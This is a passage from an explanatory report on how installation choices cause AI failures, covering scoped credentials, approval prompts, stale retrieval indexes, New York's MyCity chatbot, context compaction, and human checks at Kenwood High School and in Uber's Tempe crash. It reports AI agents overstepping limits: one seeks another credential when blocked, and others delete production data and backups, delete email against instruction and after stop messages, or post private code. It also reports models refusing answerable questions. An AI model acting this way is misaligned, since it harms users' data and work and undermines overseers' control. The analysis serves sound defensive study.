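A scoped credential, which allows only certain actions or works only in certain places, narrows the gap before the agent starts. The main drawback is the staff time needed to work out what each job requires, issue a token for it and replace the token when the job changes. If the token is too narrow, the agent gets stuck, and the PocketOS agent went looking for another credential when that happened. The integrator therefore also has to keep broader credentials out of every file the agent can read.

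Separate test and production systems cost money every month. Sharing them saved Grigorev $5 to $10 on his small website, which was not worth it in hindsight, but a large company may have to run a second copy of many servers and keep its test data realistic. Separation also depends on limiting what each credential can access. PocketOS had a staging environment, but a token that worked outside it made the separation useless. A case from July 2026 seems similar, though the public evidence is thinner. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and that backups recovered only part of the data.

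Approvals cost attention. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, q the chance that the person asked would catch it, L the time lost if it goes ahead and c the time it takes to answer. Asking is worthwhile when:

p × q × L > c

Suppose that answering a prompt takes one minute and the person catches half of the wrong actions. For a deletion that would take 24 hours (1,440 minutes) to repair, asking saves time on average if more than one such deletion in 720 is wrong. For an edit that takes two minutes to undo, asking never saves time, because even if every edit were wrong, it would prevent an average of only one minute of repair. Asking about every edit also means the person catches fewer wrong deletions, since people who see too many prompts stop reading them, much as hospital staff stop answering alerts.

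The evidence that approvals work is encouraging but imperfect. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran programming agents on 500 harmless tasks containing traps, such as a request to tidy a folder that held the only copy of some passwords. OpenHands, a scaffold that asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Three more permissive products, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. With the same model, Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also finished slightly more of its tasks (74.8%, against 70% to 74% for the others), but its figure excludes runs that timed out and may therefore be inflated.

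The four products differ in more than their approval policies, so the policies may not explain all of the difference in results. OpenHands was also one of the three scaffolds that Zhang and colleagues used, and in their study all three overstepped at nearly the same rate, between 18.1% and 19.7%. That study used different tasks, but it also handled approval differently, letting the agent decide when to consult the user. Agents that asked before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not be the cause, since cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas Grigorev let "destroy" run.

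Users complain about needless questions, but they seem to complain more when an agent fails to ask. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of delegation failures from the user's side, counted 81 cases of an agent asking when it should have carried on and 276 of an agent taking a consequential step without asking. The difference may only reflect how rarely current agents ask.

Writing the limits into the request takes much less work than any of these, but its effect is hard to predict. On 76 tasks chosen for a first experiment, Qu and colleagues removed a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do, and the overstepping rate of Claude Code running GLM-4.6 rose from zero to 17.1%. When they also varied other features of the tasks, the difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

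Grigorev has gone further than requiring approvals and no longer lets his agents run Terraform commands or write files. He reviews every plan and types the commands himself, so he loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Of these remedies, only backups the agent cannot delete still help after everything else has failed. Grigorev's and Crane's agents were able to delete theirs. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night an automatic job also builds a database from the latest backup, runs a query to check that it works, and then stops the database so that he pays only for storage. The build takes 20 to 30 minutes. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway began holding volumes deleted through its API for 48 hours in case the customer changes their mind, as it already did for volumes deleted through its dashboard. This requires two more days of storage, and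 customers who want data gone at once have to wait.

Backups don't prevent the outage, and they don't include anything that arrived after the last copy. With one backup at 2 a.m., a deletion at 11 p.m. destroys any homework that arrived in the 21 hours between. Backups also don't help when an agent discloses sensitive information. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulated tasks, the user let the agent consult a programming forum about an error. The agent found the right fix but also posted the user's sensitive code in a public reply.

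## Missing or outdated context

Terraform began rebuilding Grigorev's whole platform because the file listing what already existed was on another computer. Language models can also fail because they lack information. A model's weights hold what it learned in training, which ended before the installer started work and usually included none of the site's internal rules, customer records or current prices. The weights may also hold an old version of a public rule. Any missing or updated information has to come from the model's *context*, which is all the text it can read when it answers.

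That text has several sources. The installer writes standing instructions and connects a collection of documents. The scaffold adds tool results and the conversation history, which it may shorten to save space. Anthropic's caching bug removed far too much of that history. Any of these sources can be incomplete without looking incomplete. For example, if a billing tool returns only the first 50 of a customer's 80 invoices without mentioning the rest, and those 50 are all paid, the model will probably answer that the customer owes nothing.

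### From document to answer

Most document collections are too large to send with every question. Integrators therefore use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software finds a few relevant passages and adds them to the context. It usually works like this:

1. Splitting: a program cuts each document into passages of perhaps 200 words.
2. Indexing: an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program stores both.
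3. Searching: when a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and looks for the most similar passages.
4. Inserting: the software pastes the best few passages into the context, next to the question.

If the vectors all have length 1, a common measure of similarity is:

similarity(a, b) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Suppose a furniture shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14 last week. It updated its website, but its chatbot's index is a month old. A customer asks how long they have to return a sofa. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. The question's vector is (0.8, 0.6), the old returns passage's is (0.6, 0.8) and a delivery passage's is (0, 1). The returns passage scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the delivery passage 0.60, so the software inserts the returns passage and the model answers "30 days". The customer sends the sofa back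 on day 20, and the shop refuses it.

The search found the best passage in the index, and the model reported it accurately. The false assumption was that the index matched the shop's current policy. If the shop rebuilds the index every 30 days, a policy change takes 15 days on average to reach it. At 40 questions a day about returns, that makes 600 wrong answers. Rebuilding every night would cut this to about 20. No error message appears in either case. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 publicly documented AI failures as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review.

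Adding the new page to the index may not help if the old one is still there. If the new passage has the vector (0.96, 0.28), it scores 0.94, slightly less than the old one, because the measure compares meanings, not dates. If the software inserts only the best match, the answer is still "30 days". If it inserts both, the model has to choose between contradictory passages, and the date that would show which is current may have been at the top of the page, in a passage that the splitting step cut off.

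A missing document is just as hard to notice. For example, the rule that customers can't return made-to-order sofas may be in a scanned file that the indexing program couldn't read. The search still returns the closest passages it has, unless the integrator has set a minimum score. Truncation can also leave out the rule. If the software allows 1,000 tokens for documents and finds five 300-token passages, it may insert three and drop the other two without warning, even if one of them contains the rule. Raising the limit helps only up to a point, because models sometimes fail to use material in the middle of a long context.

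### What models do with poor documents

An instruction can make a large difference when the context contains no evidence. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test with 100 questions and no supporting documents. GPT-4o-mini answered all 100 by default and none when told to decline if it lacked evidence. The test counted every answer as a failure, even a correct one from memory, so it measures instruction-following more than accuracy. But an integrator who wants a chatbot to answer only from the supplied documents can't assume it will do so without being told.

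Models can also conclude that something didn't happen because the documents don't mention it. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a question about how much a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing.

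An outdated policy is harder to deal with than a missing one because it looks like a complete answer. Setiawan (2026) made the closest measurement in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, giving three small models the same questions with supportive, degraded, missing or misleading passages. The models were told to decline when unsure, and they did so reliably when the evidence was missing. With misleading passages, they still answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the wrong name Setiawan had planted, which is about 26% of all the misleading cases. Larger models may do better, and a planted name is not quite the same as an old policy.

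Setiawan also tried checking for conflicts before accepting an answer. One check cut the 41.6% to 13.3% but rejected many correct answers. Another kept more of the correct answers but failed when the model's memory and the misleading passage contained the same wrong answer. This is a particular risk with public rules that changed recently, because the training data and the old index may both contain the previous version.

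Instructions to be careful can also make a model decline too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 25.9% of the questions that could be answered from the supplied documents, Llama-3.1-8B 21.3% and a large Qwen model 12.0%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) reports that in pilot runs, a third of one commercial product's failures were refusals to answer when the retrieved text contained the answer. An installer who counts only false statements as failures would treat these refusals as successes.

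Supplying the right page and asking again can show whether a wrong answer came from a missing document or from poor reading. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *CIVI* for questions about government services. They had Claude Opus 4.6 generate multiple-choice questions from 576 official web pages in Canada, the United States and Australia, and kept the 4,097 that two human reviewers both accepted. They then gave the questions to ten models with a web search tool. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78.3% right. Five people with a search engine and no time limit averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions. The models' average accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on local ones.

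For each wrong answer, Liu and colleagues turned search off, put the correct page in the context and reran the question. Depending on the model, 2.3% to 4.8% of failures persisted. They then examined the original searches for the rest. On average, the model had never searched in 34.5% of all failures and had searched but missed the right page in 37.6%, so in 72.1% it answered without the page it needed. In most of the others, roughly a quarter of the total, it had retrieved the page and still answered incorrectly.

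The rerun was easier than real use because the model received one page that was certain to contain the answer, instead of several that might not, so the 72.1% doesn't mean that better search would fix that share of failures. None of the ten models tested is among today's strongest. Still, the results show that providing a search tool is not enough. Gemini 3 Flash used it on only 13.5% of questions. A single round of retrieval, like the furniture shop's, raised average accuracy by less than one point over using no documents, while letting the models run their own searches raised it by ten points.

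### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, New York launched a chatbot to answer questions from business owners. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services, and New York City (2023) promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The news organisation The Markup tested it and reported in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, first published in March 2024, that the chatbot said employers could take workers' tips, landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and restaurants could stop accepting cash. These answers were wrong, apart from narrow exceptions. One reporter had received the correct answer about vouchers, but when ten staff members each asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one.

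Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported that the city's chatbot also approved of firing a worker who complains about sexual harassment and of serving cheese that a rat had bitten. The city's small business commissioner had said at a panel discussion in March 2024 that an error like that of Air Canada's chatbot, which misstated a refund rule, "can't happen to government".

The city kept the chatbot online and added a notice to its page warning people not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. But when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The city had apparently not included this limit in the model's context.

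New York City's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* lists the later changes. Staff adjusted the instructions and configuration in April, then switched to GPT-4 Turbo in May and GPT-4o in June. In March 2025 the city added content from 311, its public information line.

By then, refusals had become a common problem. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes the city's own review of 48 questions the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot gave no answer to 23 of them, including one about who the mayor was. When auditors asked where a restaurant could put its trash, the chatbot declined, then gave a detailed answer to the same question. It also failed to help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but gave a detailed reply when the auditors changed the end to "5 year old kid".

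The technology office replied that the chatbot was over 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the wrong number of prompts, and that using all the questions asked would give 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, 50 of the 70 people who rated an answer disliked it, which the auditors reported as 71%. The office preferred to count those 50 as a share of all responses, which gave about 2.25% because users asked more than 2,200 questions in those months. About 97% of the questions received no rating, so neither percentage measures how often the chatbot was right.

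In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

### Missing documents or a weak model?

Missing documents probably explain some of the chatbot's wrong answers in 2024. Its page told visitors that it used information from the Department of Small Business Services, but the cash rule is on the website of a different agency, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, and several of the other errors concerned landlords. This evidence is only suggestive, because the business pages may have covered some of these rules too. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) roughly estimates that such a chatbot would have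 to respect 2,000 separate provisions, so the city could hardly have written them all into its standing instructions.

But a missing document doesn't explain why the chatbot answered at all. It stated that "there are no regulations in New York City" requiring businesses to accept cash, much like the model that inferred a company had raised no money. A better model, or the same model with better instructions, might have declined to answer.

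In testimony transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024), the city's technology chief, Matthew Fraser, attributed the chatbot's errors to the model. He said that the first version had used the older GPT-3.5 and that newer models made better decisions about what to output. The upgrades could have tested this explanation, since the city's list for 2024 mentions no new documents for the chatbot. But the city also changed the instructions, so any improvement could have come from those. At the same hearing, in September 2024, a council member said that people had still been getting inaccurate basic information the week before.

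Missing documents can't easily explain the refusals of 2025. If the chatbot could give a detailed answer about trash on the second attempt, the material was probably there the first time. The search, a filter for off-topic questions or random variation in the model could each have caused the refusal. To find the cause, the city would need to check which passages the software retrieved for each bad answer, then supply the right page and ask again, as Liu and colleagues did. Neither the audit nor the city's report includes such a test.

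On this evidence, the model was probably too weak for the job in 2024, but the city chose it, wrote its instructions and decided which questions it would answer.

### The instruction that Summer Yue's agent lost

An instruction can also be in the context at the start of a task and disappear before the end. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, many scaffolds ask a model to summarise the older messages, then replace those messages with the summary. This is called condensing or *compaction*. The agent can continue working, but it loses anything the summary left out.

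Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, believes this happened to her in February 2026. After using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small test inbox, she connected it to her real one. In a post reproduced by Willison, she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction" and started deleting email. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

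The explanation is plausible and accounts for the success of the earlier trial, since a small inbox would never have filled the context. But it is Yue's own explanation, and she was unsure about part of it. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find but might have missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete her emails.

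Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue sent three messages between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. telling it to stop. A summary of older messages would not have removed these new ones. The scaffold may not have passed them to the model until a batch of commands had finished, or the model may have received them and continued. Yue later asked whether the agent remembered her rule, and it replied that it did and had violated it. Its reply is weak evidence that the rule had stayed in the context, because her question had just put it back there.

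Repeated summarizing can lose an instruction over a long task, even if each summary is fairly reliable. If an instruction has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, its chance of surviving ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An integrator can avoid this by putting the rule in the standing instructions and having the scaffold send them in full with every request. The model may still misread the rule, give more weight to something else in the context or not follow it.

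If Yue had given the agent a credential that could read email but not delete it, the mail server would have refused every deletion, whatever was in the agent's context. She did eventually want some messages deleted, so a separate program could have had permission to delete email and deleted only the messages she ticked in a list. That would have taken more work to set up than typing an instruction, and she would have had to read the list.

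The agent would still need instructions about which messages matter, because a mail server can't determine that. But the block on deletion would limit the damage if those instructions were missing.

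## Staff procedures and disabled safeguards

An AI system's output has an effect only when a person or another machine acts on it. For example, a person reads an alert and decides whether to call the police, or another program receives a command and applies the brakes. The rules about who receives an output, what they may do with it and who can withdraw it are therefore part of the installation, as are the older safeguards that the installer leaves on or switches off.

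### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

In 2023 the public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, began connecting their security cameras to gun-detection software from Omnilert, a Virginia company. When the software gives an object a score above a threshold, Omnilert's staff look at the picture. If they think it may show a gun, they forward it to the school system's safety staff, who either validate the alert and notify the police or cancel it.

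On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The software flagged him and, according to a later lawsuit, gave a 90% probability of a firearm (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026). The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | What happened |
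|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert after its reviewers agree that the picture resembles a gun |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

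Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and found only the Doritos bag.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings that November. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. Zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed that text only after trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

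According to the lawsuit, the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert. A screenshot doesn't change when somebody cancels the alert, so anyone who received it would still see a possible gun. The procedure relied on whoever acted on an alert knowing its current status, but neither the text messages nor the call to the precinct ensured this. The police department's own representative had helped cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. The department told The Baltimore Banner that its officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time", which may be true, but that information was out of date.

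It is also unclear how well the staff knew the procedure. A school system spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that principals should contact the central security office. The inspector general could not confirm that principals had attended the original training, because the school system provided no attendance logs. Principals received alerts only "for awareness purposes", but nothing prevented them from acting on one.

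Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of missing a cancellation and passing the alert on, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, with three recipients and 26% with fifteen. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told the Banner that "principals are not security experts". But if the gun is real, this may delay the warning to people in the building.

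Omnilert said its technology worked as intended because it found an object that looked like a gun and sent the picture to people for review. Its spokesperson said the object in the picture still looks like a gun to most people, while Allen, who saw the picture, said it "looked like a bag of chips". The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and movement of Allen's hand. Omnilert's defence is reasonable for the detector, since the school system's reviewers resolved the alert within two minutes, but it is weaker for the whole product, because the product's notifications made the cancellation easy to miss.

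The inspector general's figures show how much the system depends on its reviewers. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded over two years required a call to the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the schools, and fewer than four would require a call to the police. Matthews points out that the other forwarded alerts weren't all errors, because some showed replica guns or objects worth inspecting.

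The school system retrained its administrators in November 2025 and accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which included using Omnilert's app instead of text messages and reviewing how many people receive alerts. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, police responded to another alert at Parkville High School and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

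On November 17, 2026, Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. In their complaint, quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026), they allege that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". They want a court to bar the county from using the system until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. In a separate suit, a student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 alleges that Omnilert's system failed to detect the gun. That student is also suing the company that installed and maintained the system. No court has yet established the allegations in either case.

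### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's original safety equipment is a better example of wrong installation than Uber's system, which was still in development. Volvo had fitted a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could both detect pedestrians. They worked when a person drove but switched off whenever Uber's system took over.

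The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, explains in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) why Volvo's safeguards were disabled. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no way to prioritize one system if both sent commands.

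Volvo later simulated the crash with its own equipment switched on, varying the woman's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But when the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard car either avoided it or slowed significantly before hitting it.

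Uber's system was less capable in some respects than the equipment it replaced. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other, and each time it ignored her earlier positions. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if hard braking could no longer prevent the crash.

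The system therefore sounded its alarm about 0.2 seconds before impact. At 40 mph, a car travels 3.6 metres in that time. With the hardest braking that police measured on that road, it would need about 18 metres to stop.

The remaining safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a video on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

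Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet made recording easier and it could run more cars with one person in each. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, usually after someone reported a possible violation, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

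The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not include the disabling of Volvo's automatic braking in that statement, but it found separately that disabling it without fully replacing it increased the risk.

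This isn't a division of legal blame, which the NTSB does not assign. The operator had no excuse for watching a video, but Uber had removed both the second person and Volvo's braking, so any lapse by her was much more likely to kill someone. (The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone".)

Uber had resolved the technical conflict by the time it resumed road tests nine months later. It had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands should take priority, and Volvo's braking now stayed on. Uber also put the second person back in the car and added a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

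### Face matches that police treated as identifications

A face-recognition search of a large database may return a lookalike instead of the culprit, even with a high match threshold. A match can give police a reason to investigate someone, but it doesn't prove that the person committed the crime.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home in 2020, in front of his wife and two daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The accusation rested on two blurry surveillance photos, according to Metro Times, and the facial recognition software's match was wrong. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 to settle his lawsuit, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

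The ACLU of Michigan, which helped represent Williams, describes the main terms:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face-recognition result, or because of a photo lineup that directly follows one.
- They may not hold a lineup based on a match unless independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
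- The department must audit cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A court can enforce the agreement for four years. If the audit finds an arrest made without independent evidence, police must notify a prosecutor, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

The lineup rules matter because a witness's choice may repeat the software's mistake. Suppose, using invented rates, that one match in five is right, so the odds that a matched person is guilty are 1 to 4. Suppose also that a witness picks the culprit out of a lineup 80% of the time and an unrelated innocent person 10% of the time. For an ordinary suspect with the same odds, a positive identification would multiply them by 8, giving 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of guilt. But the software chose this person for looking like the culprit, so a witness might pick an innocent match 50% of the time. The identification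 then multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and the chance of guilt is 29%. An officer who treats the lineup as independent confirmation would put it at 67%.

A written rule doesn't help if nobody enforces it. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. His complaint says the department's policy treated face recognition only as a source of leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which often protects US officials from lawsuits.

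Angela Lipps was arrested much further from the alleged crime. US marshals took her into custody at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025, while she was babysitting four children, and she spent six months in jail. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) reports that police deny wrongdoing. In June 2026 a Florida man, Robert Dillon, also sued several law enforcement agencies. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The count covers only cases that became public, and it doesn't give an error rate without the number of searches.

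### Automation bias and complacency

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite seeing evidence that contradicts it. The Rite Aid employees who called the police on a Black woman over a picture of a white woman are an extreme example. *Automation complacency* is a failure to watch a machine closely enough to notice such evidence, usually because the machine rarely goes wrong.

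The NTSB reviewed the research and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Studies have found complacency in air traffic control, aircraft accidents and simulated industrial control rooms. Complacency is weaker in simple tasks, and people detect failures less often when failures are rare. The Tempe operator's record fits this pattern, although it can't prove the cause. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and earned an award for her performance a few months earlier. The research the NTSB cites dates from 1982 to 2010 and doesn't show how strong these effects are among school principals or detectives.

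Complacency in the person monitoring a system can cancel out an improvement to the system. Suppose that a system makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 1,000 and the person catches 90% of them, so one trip in 10,000 ends badly. The developer then cuts the mistakes to one trip in 5,000. If the person, with less to do, now catches only 40%, then 1.2 trips in 10,000 end badly, slightly more than before. The figures are hypothetical, but because a change in the system can change how well the person monitors it, a deployer can't measure the two separately and then multiply the results.

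### What a human check needs

Staff need enough time to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. Uber's alarm left the operator 0.2 seconds, so the operator could have prevented the crash only by watching the road continuously. The Kenwood reviewers needed about two minutes and had enough time. Police investigating a past theft or fraud usually have days, so lack of time rarely justifies skipping an alibi check.

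The checker also needs information that the system didn't use, or the skill to judge the same information better. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the picture that had triggered the software and agreed with its result. The school system's reviewers also received a short video and judged the alert correctly, but the principal watched video too and still reported it. Extra footage was evidently not enough without training and knowledge of the alert's current status. MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet* describes a similar weakness in Britain's use of an English-language test for immigrants, where voice-recognition software flagged suspected cheats. Staff checked every flagged recording but lacked adequate training, and the government, which did not understand how often the software was wrong, cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error.

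Reviewers with the authority to cancel an alert also need the power to stop the response to it. The Kenwood reviewers could cancel an alert inside Omnilert's system, but they couldn't stop a principal or a dispatcher from acting on it. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers propose that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system, that dispatchers be required to check an alert's status before sending officers, and that nobody be allowed to override a cancellation without the designated reviewers' agreement. The last rule needs an exception for someone who can see a gun, because a mistaken cancellation could otherwise delay help during a shooting.

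The low base rate of real cases is harder to fix. If a safety team reviews 30 alerts a week and a real gun appears once every seven weeks, the team dismisses about 209 alerts for each real one. Adding two realistic test alerts a week would raise the share that needs a response from about 0.5% to nearly 7%. The school could also use these 104 tests a year to measure how often its reviewers miss a gun. But a test alert mistaken for a real one could send armed officers to a school, so the deployer would first need a reliable way to cancel test alerts for everyone who receives them.

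## Testing for misconfiguration before release

Test alerts are risky at a working school, but before release a developer or integrator can deliberately misconfigure the same system without endangering anyone. Developers rarely do this in ordinary evaluations, which measure how capable a model is, so they run it with the right chat template, complete documents and working tools. In the formula K, S ⊢ R, they keep the assumptions in K true and test only S, so the results can't show what the system does when one of those assumptions is false.

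*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) points out that three well-known agent benchmarks assume that searches return results and file writes succeed. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) argues more broadly that a high score shows what an agent can do under test, not whether it is ready for use. The paper promotes a readiness index from Bousetouane's company, ProofAgent.ai, so Bousetouane has an interest in that conclusion. But the conclusion is supported by Claude Code's caching bug, which got through Anthropic's automated tests.

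### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately breaking a condition in a test to see how the system responds. To test an installation this way, a developer or integrator can follow four steps:

1. List the assumptions of use, including those that always hold in the developer's office and that nobody has written down.
2. Find a way to break each one, such as changing the units of a reading, removing a document or renaming a tool's parameter.
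3. Run a set of tasks with everything correct, then run the same tasks with one assumption broken.
4. Record whether the system stopped, warned somebody, got the right result anyway or carried on and got it wrong.

The *silent failure rate* is the share of injected faults that yield a wrong result without a warning:

silent failure rate = wrong results without a warning / injected faults

Suppose the furniture shop replaces its chatbot with an agent that answers questions and pays refunds. The integrator runs 50 tasks for each fault and gets these invented results:

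| Fault | Stopped | Warned | Right anyway | Wrong, no warning | Silent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order database unavailable | 38 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 4% |
| Tool parameter renamed | 20 | 22 | 5 | 3 | 6% |
| Refund tool reads euros as cents | 5 | 21 | 0 | 24 | 48% |
| Only the first 50 invoices returned | 0 | 6 | 22 | 22 | 44% |
| Returns policy a month out of date | 0 | 4 | 16 | 30 | 60% |
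| No fault | 0 | 3 | 45 | 2 | (4% wrong) |

Across the five faults, the silent failure rate is 81 out of 250, or 32%. That average depends heavily on which faults are chosen. If the integrator added five more faults that produce error messages, each with a silent failure rate of 4%, the average would fall to 18% without any change to the agent. The rates for individual faults are therefore more useful. Bousetouane's index caps the overall score when a critical check fails, so good results elsewhere can't offset the failure. The shop could similarly refuse to release the agent until it handles an outdated policy properly.

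The runs without a fault are needed for comparison. The agent was wrong in 4% of them, so the 4% for an unavailable database is no evidence that the fault did any harm. These runs are also used to measure how often the agent gives false warnings. An agent that warned about every task would have a silent failure rate of zero, but staff would soon ignore its warnings.

Fifty runs can't rule out a rare failure. A system that fails silently 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing all 50 without a silent failure (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

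When a fault causes silent failures, the next step is to look for a check that would catch it. Bajaj distinguishes failures that a known but missing check would catch from failures that no available signal could reveal. The shop can catch an outdated policy by comparing the dates of its index and its website. But if the manager has announced a new policy only at a staff meeting, no software can detect the change.

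### Configuration errors in ordinary software

Engineers were testing databases and web servers this way long before language models. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 real errors in a commercial storage system and four open-source systems. Depending on the system, 38% to 54% of the parameter mistakes broke a clear rule about format or values, so a program could have caught them. But 22% to 57% of all the errors involved settings outside the system, sometimes on another computer, and testing a product by itself would miss many of those.

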